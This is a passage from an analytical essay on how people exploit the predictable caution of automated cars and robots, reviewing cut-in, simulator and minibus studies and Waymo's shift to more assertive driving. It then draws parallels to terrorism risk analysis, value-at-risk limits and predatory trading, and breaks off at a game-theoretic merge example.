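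One cause of freezing is uncertainty about where people will go, which can widen the robot's safety margins until they fill the room. But a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will go, as Trautman (2013) shows in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Suppose people stand in a grid, one metre apart, and the robot must keep 0.6 metres from each of them. Passing between two neighbours would bring it within half a metre of at least one of them, so it cannot move through the crowd even when σ is zero. It could pass if both neighbours moved ten centimetres aside.

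People in crowds often make room for one another. Trautman's planner therefore predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together, and assigns a low probability to any combination in which two of them come too close. He tested it in a study of 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria. At close to one person per square metre, it did about as well as a human remotely controlling the robot. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

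Camara and Fox also use the term "freezing robot problem" for exploited cars, but freezing and exploitation have different causes. A robot can freeze on its first day if the crowd is dense enough, even when everyone is willing to let it through. A single pedestrian on an otherwise empty street can exploit a car if they know it will stop. Exploitation should therefore become more common as people get used to the car, but freezing need not.

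Trautman's remedy does not prevent exploitation either. If someone refuses to make room, his robot detects this and goes around them. This is sensible in a cafeteria, but anyone who has seen it knows that the robot will give way if they refuse to make room.

### What holds pedestrians back

Pedestrians can exploit a car's caution only when the car is physically able to stop. With a reaction time of half a second on dry tarmac, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 21 metres from 50 km/h. Camara and Fox call the area within this distance the crash zone, because neither the car nor the pedestrian can prevent a collision there. The trust zone lies beyond it, where the car can still stop but the pedestrian cannot get clear unless the car slows down. A pedestrian who steps out there is relying on the car's policy to make it yield, and has less time to decide whether to step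 out when traffic is faster.

Pedestrians also have to know which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that, while these cars are being introduced, people may be unable to tell them from other cars and may wait until they are sure a car has seen them. In the crosswalk example, pedestrians who cannot tell the two kinds apart respond to the average risk, so they keep waiting until about 91% of cars are the more reliable kind.

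This protection is weaker where automated cars have conspicuous sensors, but mistaking an old car for a new one is still dangerous. In the example, stepping out in front of an old car is 100 times as dangerous as stepping out in front of a new one. If just 1% of the people who step out have made that mistake, they account for about half of all collisions.

The law can reduce what pedestrians gain by stepping in front of a cautious car. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a future in which pedestrians fear a ticket instead of a collision, and are usually liable if a car hits them while they are breaking the law. If crossing first saves someone ten seconds, which they value at five cents, a $50 fine would cancel the gain even if the police caught only one offender in 1,000, because the expected fine would also be five cents. But this works only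 where stepping out is illegal, which excludes crossings where pedestrians have priority.

Courtesy is harder to quantify. The same article notes that local custom affects who yields, and someone raised to wait for cars may keep waiting after the danger has gone. The threshold rule leaves out custom, so it probably overstates how quickly people would change their behavior. But the custom may fade if people see others step out and save time without getting hurt.

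People may also fear that the car's sensors will miss them. Their decision depends on the p they believe in, and they can learn little about very small risks from personal experience. Someone who has seen a car stop 300 times out of 300 can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 100 times. Establishing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 stops without a failure. Pedestrians therefore have to rely on the car's reputation, which may overstate or understate its reliability. If they wrongly believed that the old car in the example was as reliable as the new one, everyone would step out, and it would hit one pedestrian in 1,000.

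Some evidence suggests that people are more careful around automated cars. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains two models of pedestrian behaviour on traffic recordings from six US cities, one on close encounters with a self-driving test car and the other on those with ordinary cars. Around the test car, the simulated pedestrians reacted sooner, crossed more slowly and yielded more often. The yielding rates come from data the models generated, so they are weaker evidence than a count of real pedestrians. Each recording also lasts only 11 seconds, too short to show whether people become bolder as they get to know the cars.

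## Evidence that people exploit cautious vehicles

Drivers risk less than pedestrians when they push in front of a cautious car, because a collision is less likely to injure them. Their loss L in the crosswalk threshold is therefore smaller, so going first can be worth the risk even if the other car is less reliable. If people exploit cautious cars, we should expect to see it among drivers first. The largest set of real-world observations comes from Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

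### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 nine-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for cut-ins, in which a vehicle changes lanes into the space just ahead of another. Each recording tracks the Waymo car and the traffic around it. They found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby. They measured the gap from the rear bumper of the vehicle cutting in to the front bumper of the vehicle behind, when the vehicle cutting in entered the lane.

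| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Share of gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Share of gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the vehicle cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median slowing of the vehicle behind over the next two seconds | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

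Drivers cutting in typically left two metres less space in front of a Waymo than in front of a human driver. Different speeds don't explain this. Among cut-ins where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was 7.51 metres for Waymos and 9.25 metres for human drivers.

But the shortest gaps were rarer in front of the Waymo, and a difference that large would seldom arise by chance. In the invented cut-in example, the whole distribution moved towards shorter gaps. Here only the middle did, so whether a guarantee holds depends on how the designer defines "unsafe". Suppose the designer had estimated the risk from how people cut in front of human drivers. The estimate would be too low if unsafe means a gap under ten metres (51.8%, when the true figure is 68.0%) and too high if it means a gap under five metres (14.4%, when the true figure is 9.1%).

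Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that very short gaps are rarer in front of the Waymo because it reliably slows down and widens them. This may be part of the reason, though they measured the gap at the moment of entry, before the car had much time to react. Speed could also matter, since vehicles follow each other more closely in slow traffic and the cut-ins in front of human drivers happened at lower speeds. The speed-matched comparison covers only the median gap, so it doesn't show whether speed explains the difference in very short gaps.

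The shorter gaps were not clearly more dangerous either. Time to collision is the gap divided by its closing speed, and in 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo the gap was not closing. In the other 61 cases the median time to collision was 10.2 seconds, against 8.3 seconds for human drivers, but the difference is not statistically significant. The paper treats the larger speed advantage as a sign that drivers close in on the Waymo and expect it to give way, but a vehicle that is ahead and going faster is pulling away. At the median gaps and speed advantages, if nobody changes speed, the gap two seconds later is 11.4 metres in front of the Waymo and 11.7 metres in front of a human driver.

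The Waymo also keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, so a driver who overtakes it can pull in soon after passing and keep moving away, which isn't possible in a tight line of cars. The Waymo's caution may well cause the shorter gaps even if no driver has noticed that the car is automated or learned how it responds. Such drivers would be reactive agents rather than strategic ones. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate this effect from drivers' intentions. The counts also don't show whether people cut in front of Waymos more often than in front of other cars, since each recording contains one Waymo and usually many other cars.

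Some of the measurements also look odd. The median lane change took 0.6 seconds in both groups, barely above the detection software's half-second minimum, so the software may have counted some movements that were not ordinary lane changes. For the Waymo, the median smallest distance during the manoeuvre is 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap at entry. That is impossible if both figures measure bumper-to-bumper distance during the same lane changes.

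### A human driver posing as a computer

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a field test in the Netherlands that avoided the problem of different driving styles by using the same driver throughout. A professional drove a Toyota Prius past 18 participants on a quiet rural road. In some runs the car looked ordinary, and in others it had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side, and the driver held the wheel low to make his hands harder to see. He aimed to drive the same way in all runs, so any difference in how participants behaved should come from what they believed about the car.

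Each participant sat in his own parked car as the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still pull out in front of it. The time left before the Prius arrived was his critical gap, the shortest gap he would accept. Critical gaps were significantly shorter when the Prius looked automated.

Before the last three "automated" runs, half of the participants read that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do. Their average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. The other half read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their average barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds. The fall in the first group was statistically significant, but the difference between the groups was not, which is unsurprising because the groups had only nine and eight people.

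When participants overtook the Prius, those who had read the favourable description pulled back in 1.3 seconds ahead of the "automated" car on average, compared with 1.7 seconds in the runs before anyone had read a description. When they followed the Prius, they kept about the same distance whether or not it looked automated. Soni and colleagues' explanation is that a driver who pulls in front relies on the car behind to brake, whereas a driver who follows has to do the braking himself. This is sensible and fits the idea that people adjust to what they think the car will do. But the position sensors had an error of about four metres, so the test could have missed a small difference in following distance.

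The participants were all men, most of them worked in science or engineering, and they could see a person in the driver's seat who might step in. More importantly, they had nothing to gain, because lowering a hand later didn't get anyone anywhere sooner. The hand signals therefore measured what participants considered safe, not how much they would take advantage of a car they knew would yield. Alhuraish and colleagues cite this test as confirming that drivers deliberately exploit automated cars, but it is better evidence that drivers trust them.

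### Most drivers in a British simulator did not change

*Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), by the transport research company TRL, describes a simulator trial with 60 drivers in Britain. TRL first told the drivers how automated cars behave and how to recognise them. Each driver then waited at a junction while 20 vehicles passed at 20 mph. The gaps between the vehicles grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds, and the driver tried to cross through one of these gaps. Automated vehicles made up 80% of the traffic in some drives and 20% in others. They had visible roof sensors but moved exactly like the other vehicles.

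Drivers accepted slightly shorter gaps when most of the traffic was automated, 4.42 seconds on average instead of 4.62. This difference, about 1.8 metres at the traffic's speed, was only just statistically significant. Drivers who were relying on automated vehicles to brake should have accepted shorter gaps in front of them, but the gap did not depend on the type of vehicle. Drivers also did not seek out automated vehicles, since the share who crossed in front of one was close to the share of automated traffic, at about 82% when 80% of the traffic was automated and about 18% when 20% was.

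In a second task, drivers on a dual carriageway wanted to overtake a slow vehicle while another car approached in the faster lane. They pulled out in front of that car in 36 of 240 drives (15%) when it was automated and in 9 of 120 (7.5%) when it was not. TRL considered these numbers too small for a statistical test, and four people accounted for nearly half of the 45 cases. Only one of the four said he had treated the automated car differently, explaining that it seemed easier to pull out in front of.

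Most participants said in interviews and questionnaires that the type of vehicle made no difference. They looked at the size of the gap and the speed of the traffic, and some noticed the sensors only after they had pulled out. They were not in a hurry and described themselves as patient and careful drivers, but a few said they would pull out in front of an automated car if they were rushed. Soni and colleagues cite a German simulator study of 17 drivers that supports this. Under time pressure, people in that study were more likely to accept a gap at an intersection when the approaching car was automated.

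Driving style also seems to matter. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* describes an experiment that varied the share of automated cars, which drove defensively, and recorded how often people turned left without yielding and how much distance they kept when changing lanes. As the share rose, aggressive drivers adapted in both situations, moderate drivers adapted only when changing lanes, and defensive drivers adapted in neither. An average over a mostly careful group like TRL's could therefore hide a minority who do take advantage. A minority can be enough to break a guarantee, since in the invented cut-in example the risk doubled when only one driver in five had learned.

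### Drivers who hesitated when the car yielded

*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that drivers did not feel most confident in front of a car that always yielded. This suggests that yielding does not automatically invite exploitation. In a virtual-reality simulator in New York, 50 drivers each met an automated car 12 times at intersections without traffic lights. The car always yielded in four meetings and never yielded in another four. In the other four it was "contingent", deciding from moment to moment whether to go, using a model trained on encounters between human drivers.

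Drivers reported significantly more hesitation in front of the always-yielding car than in front of the other two. It slowed to a steady crawl as it approached, and several participants could not tell whether it was waiting for them or about to go. One recalled occasional standoffs of up to 30 seconds with real Waymos in San Francisco. Such delays slow the car even when nobody is exploiting its caution.

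Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed how the same drivers moved. Their trial counts show who crossed first:

| Type of automated car | Human crossed first, all trials | Human crossed first when the automated car had right of way |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 151 of 199 (76%) | 54 of 75 (72%) |
| Contingent | 116 of 200 (58%) | 34 of 75 (45%) |
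| Never yields | 10 of 195 (5%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |

The experiment's design partly explains why people went first far more often against a car that gave up its right of way (second column). A car that slows down usually crosses second whatever the other driver intends, so the difference does not by itself show exploitation. Even so, people let the always-yielding car go first in about a quarter of trials. Many also did not know they were taking the car's turn. Only four of the 50 mentioned the rule that a driver yields to the car on the right, while 46 said they went by who had arrived first.

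Drivers had little chance to learn how each kind of car behaved, because the three kinds looked identical and came in random order. They could respond only to how the car in front of them was moving at that moment. Broaddus and colleagues modelled this with a formula that predicts a driver's acceleration from the preceding few seconds of both cars' movements. At the intersection where neither car had clear priority, drivers accelerated earlier when they met the always-yielding car, even in trials where that car eventually went first. They were reacting to the car's movements, whereas exploiting its policy would require recognising the car before it had shown what it would do.

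### The minibuses of La Rochelle and Trikala

The boldest claim about real streets concerns automated minibuses that the European project CityMobil2 ran in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. According to *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018), the trials suggested that once local people learned the bus would stop for any obstacle, pedestrians and other vehicles would regularly push in front of it, sometimes just for fun. The paper's source for this was a study still in preparation.

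The published study gives much weaker support. In *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019) classified 516 encounters from about 22 hours of video. Someone "tested" the bus in only five of them. A teenage girl stuck out her leg as it approached, two middle-aged men separately jumped in front to see if it would stop, and two boys ran back and forth ahead of it. In the fifth case, a man seemed to be communicating with the operator on board. At this rate, a bus running ten hours a day would still have about two such incidents a day, which passengers would notice.

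People crossed ahead of the bus in another 186 encounters. Some may have been relying on it to stop, but the video cannot show this, and Madigan and colleagues had no ordinary bus on the same route for comparison. The buses also travelled at only 7 to 14 km/h, so many people could have crossed safely without relying on them to brake. On nine occasions in Trikala, someone was more careful than necessary and stopped at a zebra crossing to let the bus through.

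The coders also identified 14 near misses, and exploitation explains few of them. Some people had their backs to the bus and noticed it late. Several near misses happened at corners where pedestrians may have been hard to see, and two happened at a zebra crossing where the bus apparently didn't stop completely. One man did jump out in front of the bus at dusk.

The videos date from about four months after the service began in each town, so some residents had time to get used to the buses. But there is no footage from the first weeks, and Madigan and colleagues think many of the people in the videos had met a bus only once or twice. The study therefore cannot show whether people became bolder with experience.

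### Exploitation or justified trust?

Some people exploit automated cars on purpose. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver who goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it is not her turn, because she knows they will stop. In TRL's trial, a 29-year-old woman said she had looked for self-driving vehicles so that she could pull out into a smaller gap. In an experiment at a one-lane bridge, 16 of 18 people in the control group bullied an automated car. Nobody has measured how common this is in ordinary traffic.

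A shorter gap alone does not prove that drivers are exploiting the car. Alhuraish and colleagues point out that drivers may have noticed, without much thought, that the car brakes smoothly and reliably, and come to consider a shorter gap safe. If the car does brake that way, their trust is justified. Drivers exploit the car only if their gain also leaves the car or its passengers worse off. In the Waymo recordings, the car slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h after a cut-in, only 1 km/h more than a human driver did, so the typical cut-in inconvenienced its passengers very little.

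A driver's motive makes no difference to the guarantee at first, since the old recordings are out of date either way, but it matters more for how the driver's behavior changes afterward. A driver who is used to a certain risk of a crash when changing lanes can leave a shorter gap if the car behind brakes better, but she has no reason to go further once the risk is back to what she is used to. A driver who exploits the car also counts on it to brake hard and lose time, so he may keep shortening the gap for as long as it gives way.

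The two drivers should also react differently if the manufacturer makes the car less deferential without weakening its emergency braking. The driver who relied on the car to give way now has a reason to back off, while the driver who trusted the brakes can carry on as before.

### Waymo makes its cars more assertive

Waymo has made roughly this change. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025, Wall Street Journal) reported that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane, which Waymos will now pass even if they have to cross a double yellow line.

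In an interview with KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley said that when a Waymo and another car arrived at a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo used to let the other car go every time. She said a Waymo that gets there first is now more likely to take its turn. Her article also describes a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian was no longer in front of it, two that changed lanes in formation in a tunnel, and one that police stopped after an illegal U-turn. These are individual sightings, so they don't show how often the cars drive like this, and the U-turn has little to do with being assertive toward other drivers.

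Ludwick's stated reason for the change in policy was disruption to traffic, which a cautious car can cause even if nobody exploits it. One regular passenger recalled sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. The comparison of the old Waymo to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of is Bindley's own. The change is therefore good evidence that caution was holding up Waymo's cars, but weak evidence that exploitation was the cause.

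It also means the earlier data are dated. The cut-in study appeared in 2026 but used the Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo's researchers published in 2021, so it describes how people drove around a more deferential car. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep an extra two metres of buffer to allow for the shorter gaps they found. But they also say the space in front of the Waymo may partly explain why people pull in so close, so a longer buffer could make the gaps even shorter.

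Reputations probably change more slowly than software. A driver who learned last year that Waymos always wait may still go first at a stop sign, even when the updated car is taking its turn. This corresponds to the cell in the narrow-bridge table where both drivers go. The Waymo can still brake, so the encounter need not end in a crash, but recordings of the older car would contain few such encounters.

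Comparing cut-in gaps before and after the change would help show why drivers left the Waymo so little room. If the gaps grew longer as people got used to the new driving style, many drivers had probably been counting on the car to give way. If the gaps stayed the same, the more likely explanation would be the open space ahead of the car or drivers' trust in its brakes.

### Shorter gaps, fewer serious crashes

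None of these studies shows that exploitation causes more crashes. Waymo told Bindley that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Phoenix and Atlanta, and reported 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers have. Unlike a forecast based on old recordings, this figure comes from streets where people could already take advantage of the cars, so it includes any harm that resulted.

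But it cannot show how much harm exploitation caused. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo had nine. If exploitation had doubled Waymo's number, Waymo would have had 4.5 without it, a reduction of 95.5% instead of 91%. A designer who had promised at most five crashes over that distance would have been right before people adapted and wrong afterwards, even though the car was still about eleven times as safe as a human driver.

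The comparison also covers only serious crashes, while shorter gaps may mostly lead to hard braking and minor bumps. And it combines miles the cars drove with different versions of the software, including older, more deferential ones. Readers could tell whether the assertive version is safer only if Waymo published crash rates for each version. Serious crashes are so rare that Waymo would need many millions of miles with each version, and it might well change the software again before then.

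## The same mistake in counter-terrorism and bank risk limits

Security agencies and bank regulators faced this problem before the makers of automated cars did. They too based policies on probabilities estimated from past behaviour, and terrorists and traders then responded to the policies.

### Two sites and ten million dollars

A government may have to protect the same buildings from storms and from terrorists. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes probabilistic risk, where the site hit is random, from strategic risk, where an adversary chooses it. In the paper's model, the damage at a site falls linearly with spending there. The defender should concentrate money on the sites where it reduces the expected loss most when the risk is probabilistic, but spread it to lower the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the risk is strategic.

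Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defender has $10 million. A hit on site A would cost 100, and each million spent there reduces that by 4. A hit on site B would cost 80, and each million spent there reduces that by 6. If a storm will strike one of the two with equal probability, a million saves 2 on average at A and 3 at B, so all the money should go to B. But an attacker who sees this budget strikes A and causes the full loss of 100. To limit what he can do, the defender spends a million dollars at A, where a solves

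100 − 4a = 80 − 6(10 − a)

This gives a = 8, and a hit on either site then costs 68.

| Budget | Spent on A | Spent on B | Expected loss if chance picks | Loss if an attacker picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against chance | 0 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| In proportion to the possible loss | 5.6 | 4.4 | 65.6 | 77.8 |
| Best against an attacker | 8 | 2 | 68 | 68 |

The middle row is included because, as Golany and colleagues note, defenders commonly divide money in proportion, which is optimal in neither case. Preparing for an attacker increases the loss by 8 if the target is random and reduces it by 32 if someone is choosing it. The preparation is therefore worthwhile if the defender thinks the probability that someone is choosing the target is above 20%.

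### When the attacker reads the risk assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security adopted a method that engineers had developed for reactor accidents. A common version multiplies three numbers:

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × loss from a successful attack

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that P(attack) can depend on the analysis used to estimate it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker sees the list. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. He picks the one in the middle, so the attacks the experts considered most likely now have a probability of zero. A less confident attacker might choose whichever attack the experts rated most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would have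 predicted his choice just as well.

Secrecy doesn't solve this, because attackers can do their own research. In the paper's main example, an attacker chooses between two plans, such as attacks on two ports. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. If the attacker knows only these odds, he chooses B. Heavily protecting B's port then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting both lightly.

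Now suppose he can find out in advance whether plan B will work. Four times in ten he learns that it won't, and switches to A. Protecting B still saves 540,000 lives, but protecting both saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

So the better defence depends on what the attacker can discover, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. Here that means protecting both ports, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000. Protecting only B could leave expected deaths at 342,000 if the attacker can test both plans and prefers A when both would work.

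They also suggest that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat, since one who can test both plans gives up 28% of the time. This is right about attempts but not about deaths, because every attack he launches succeeds. The probability of a successful attack rises from 60% when he can test neither plan to 72% when he can test both.

Records of past attacks can also mislead when skilled attackers favour one type of attack. In another invented example, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, yet type B was about twice as easy for both elite and ordinary attackers. The elite succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, and the ordinary attackers in 5% and 10%. Type A had the higher overall success rate because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary ones nearly all of the B attacks. A defender who relies on the overall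 rates and strengthens A makes things worse by pushing attackers towards B. A car designer could make the same error by judging a junction harmless from recordings made while the pushiest drivers were going another way.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, the article that Brown and Cox were answering, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) accept that terrorists adapt. They propose estimating attack probabilities given the current defences, reassessing them whenever the defences change, and showing officials the old and new estimates side by side, since nobody can be sure that the attackers have noticed the change. They also argue that numbers prevent misunderstandings. In 1951 US intelligence called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the document, meant a probability of 65%, but the State Department had understood something much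 lower. Kent then asked his co-authors what they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

Replying to a follow-up letter, Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't base an estimate on facts that only the attackers know. They quote an evaluation of a US military system for predicting crises. Naive models that largely projected the recent past forward came close to the target of 80% accuracy, but such models miss the start and end of every conflict.

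Brown and Cox seem to have the stronger argument for terrorism. Attacks are so rare that nobody can check a reassessed probability against experience before the defences change again. The proposal by Ezell and colleagues would work better on roads, where a fleet can record thousands of cut-ins after each change of policy. Security researchers still use event probabilities despite the criticism. For example, *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025), a model for choosing which homeland-security projects to fund, uses them to represent risk.

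### Value-at-risk as a chance constraint

Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a stated probability. At the 99% level over one day, it is the amount V for which

P(loss > V) = 0.01

A bank that must keep V at or below a limit M must satisfy P(loss > M) ≤ 0.01, which is a chance constraint where "unsafe" means losing more than M in a day and ε is 0.01. If returns are Gaussian with mean zero, V is 2.33 standard deviations, the same multiple as in a car's margin at that tolerance. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, based its 1996 market-risk rules on this measure.

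Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, tested several standard models on market prices from the 1990s. Losses should have exceeded the 99% forecast on 1% of days. With one common model, which estimates volatility from recent price changes and assumes a Gaussian distribution, the share ranged from 0.37% of days for US government bonds to 2.25% for Microsoft shares. This is ordinary model error, which would occur even if no trader used value-at-risk.

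A bank can also meet the limit without being safe. Daníelsson borrows an example from the mathematician Marco Avellaneda, in which a $100 bond pays $2 in interest but has a 1% chance of becoming worthless. A bank that buys 100 bonds from 100 independent issuers has a 95% value-at-risk of $106, the loss when three of them default. A bank that buys all 100 from one issuer has a 1% chance of losing $10,000. Because that chance is below 5%, the bank's 95% value-at-risk shows no loss. The average loss on the days beyond V would reveal the second bank's risk, but checking forecasts of that average takes much more data. A car's chance constraint also doesn't measure how severe a failure is, because a pass at 90 centimetres and a fatal collision both count as one unsafe trip.

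Daníelsson mainly objects that risk models treat markets like the weather, which doesn't change when somebody forecasts it. He adapts Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical relationships break down when governments base policy on them. In Daníelsson's version, "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

His example is the Russian crisis of 1998, when the volatility of some assets jumped from 16 to 40. Value-at-risk rises in proportion to volatility, so a bank that held only such assets and was already at its limit would have had to sell 60% of them to comply. Most institutions used similar models and many had similar limits, so they sold together, and prices fell further and buyers disappeared.

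### Risk that everyone's response creates

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) calls this endogenous risk, meaning risk from shocks that arise or grow inside the system. It compares this risk to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed violently when crowds walked onto it on its opening day in June 2000. People push slightly to the left and right as they walk, and in a crowd these pushes should cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which made it move more. The chance that a thousand people fall into step is practically zero if they walk independently, but close to one if the bridge is moving under them.

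A later paper by Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (2010), describes the outcome as a fixed point, where the risk people perceive produces exactly that much actual risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside news alone would cause a daily volatility of 1%, and traders' precautions add half of whatever volatility they expect. If they expect 1%, they get 1.5%. If they then expect 1.5%, they get 1.75%, and so on until expected and actual volatility meet at 2%. A margin based on the original 1% would be half as wide as it should be. If precautions added the whole of the expected volatility, the two would never meet. Mahrous and Di Pietro's limit for predictors has the same threshold, which is a response as large as the change that caused it.

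The stock market crash of October 1987 shows that this can happen without regulation. Funds worth about $100 billion, some 3% of the market, followed portfolio insurance, a rule for selling shares as prices fall. Over the three trading days before the crash, the funds should have sold about $12 billion of shares under the rule, but they sold only about $4 billion. They still had the rest to sell when the market opened on Monday. The rule had worked while few people were using it at once. Danielsson and Shin accept that traders can treat risk as coming from outside when opinions and positions are diverse.

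Practitioners such as Jan-Peter Onstwedder, a risk manager quoted on VoxEU, have a reasonable complaint about this criticism. He wrote that he knew the faults of models based on the past but needed something practical for setting limits, and he asked the critics to offer an alternative. Danielsson (2008) accepts in *Blame the models* that such models are useful for frequent small losses inside a firm, but not for events that threaten the whole system. Regulators have not limited the models to that use, and Danielsson writes in his blog post *Why do we rely so much on models* that regulations rely on them much more than in 2007.

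### Profiting from a forced sale

The banks that sold in 1998 were mostly reactive agents. Each followed its own limit and wasn't trying to gain from the others' trouble. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) studies strategic agents who do gain from someone else's forced sale. If traders know that a rival has to sell, they can sell before or alongside it, then buy back at a lower price after the rival's sales have pushed the price down. They can predict when the forced sale will happen if they know the rival's risk limit or stop-loss order.

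In the paper's numerical example, two traders hold eight shares each at a price of 116, and one of them has to sell everything. Each share sold lowers the price by 1. If the other trader did nothing, the price would fall to 108 and the seller would get an average of 112 per share. Instead, the other trader sells his own eight shares at the same time. The price falls to 100, and the forced seller averages 108 per share, 32 less in total. The other trader then buys ten shares as the price recovers to 110. This leaves him 32 better off than if he had waited for the sale to end and then bought two shares.

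Predators can also cause the crisis they profit from. If a trader has to sell once his wealth drops below some level, others can push the price down until he must sell. The paper's evidence from real markets is largely anecdotal, including press allegations that banks traded against the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. The two mechanisms can also occur together. According to an official report on the 1987 crash quoted in the paper, some aggressive institutions sold because they expected the portfolio insurers to sell more.

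Competition among the predators limits the damage, because each wants to buy back before the others. When a third of the traders are in distress and the total holdings stay the same, the price falls 3.3 points below its final level with two predators, 0.8 with six and 0.3 with 18.

### From terrorists and traders to drivers

A terrorist wants to cause damage, so a defender who evens out the possible damage across targets removes the terrorist's best option. A driver who cuts in to save time looks for situations where the car gives way most, which may not be the ones where a crash would be worst. A car designer who copied the defender's budget would spend heavily on manoeuvres that almost no ordinary driver would try. That budget would suit the rare person who wants to make the car crash. For everyone else, the designer needs to know what other drivers gain from each of the car's responses,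 because those gains indicate where drivers will change their behaviour.

The predatory trader is a closer match for that driver, since both profit from a reaction that a safety rule makes predictable. But his gain is exactly his victim's loss, and he may do even better if the victim collapses. The driver can save several seconds while delaying the car's passengers by only one or two, and her own risk of injury limits how far she will go. Competition among drivers doesn't help the car, because each additional driver who cuts in delays it further. Brunnermeier and Pedersen treat the danger of predation as an argument against very strict disclosure of what funds hold, but a car can't easily hide its policy, because it shows other drivers how it responds every time it brakes.

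Endogenous risk can arise without ill will or even self-interest, so it could carry over to roads with little change. Automated cars that run the same software may all brake or widen their margins in response to each other, just as banks with the same limits all sold. A trial with a few of these cars among human drivers might never show this. Similarly, engineers later found that the Millennium Bridge's movement grew only slightly as the crowd increased to 156 people, then rose sharply when ten more stepped on.

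## Driving models that treat other drivers as players

If designers know what other drivers gain from each of a car's responses, they can build those gains into its planning software. Game-theoretic planners do this by giving every driver a reward function, a formula that scores each outcome for that driver, and working out which action would score best. The conditional predictors described earlier learn from recordings, so they reproduce responses to policies that drivers have already encountered. A reward function could in principle predict how people will respond to a new policy before it is used on the road.

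The planner also has to assume something about how drivers reason about the car. The main models differ mostly in this assumption, and they can lead to different actions even when they use the same reward functions.

Suppose an automated car has to merge into a lane just as a human driver comes up alongside. The car can push in ahead of her or wait and merge behind, and she can yield or hold her speed. The numbers in the table are invented. Each cell gives the car's payoff first and hers second, in seconds gained or lost compared with an orderly merge behind her. If the car pushes in and she holds her speed, they crash or nearly crash, which counts as a loss of 50 seconds for each.

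| | Human yields | Human holds her speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Car pushes in** | 2, −3 | −50, −50 |
| **Car waits** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

### The car leads and the human follows

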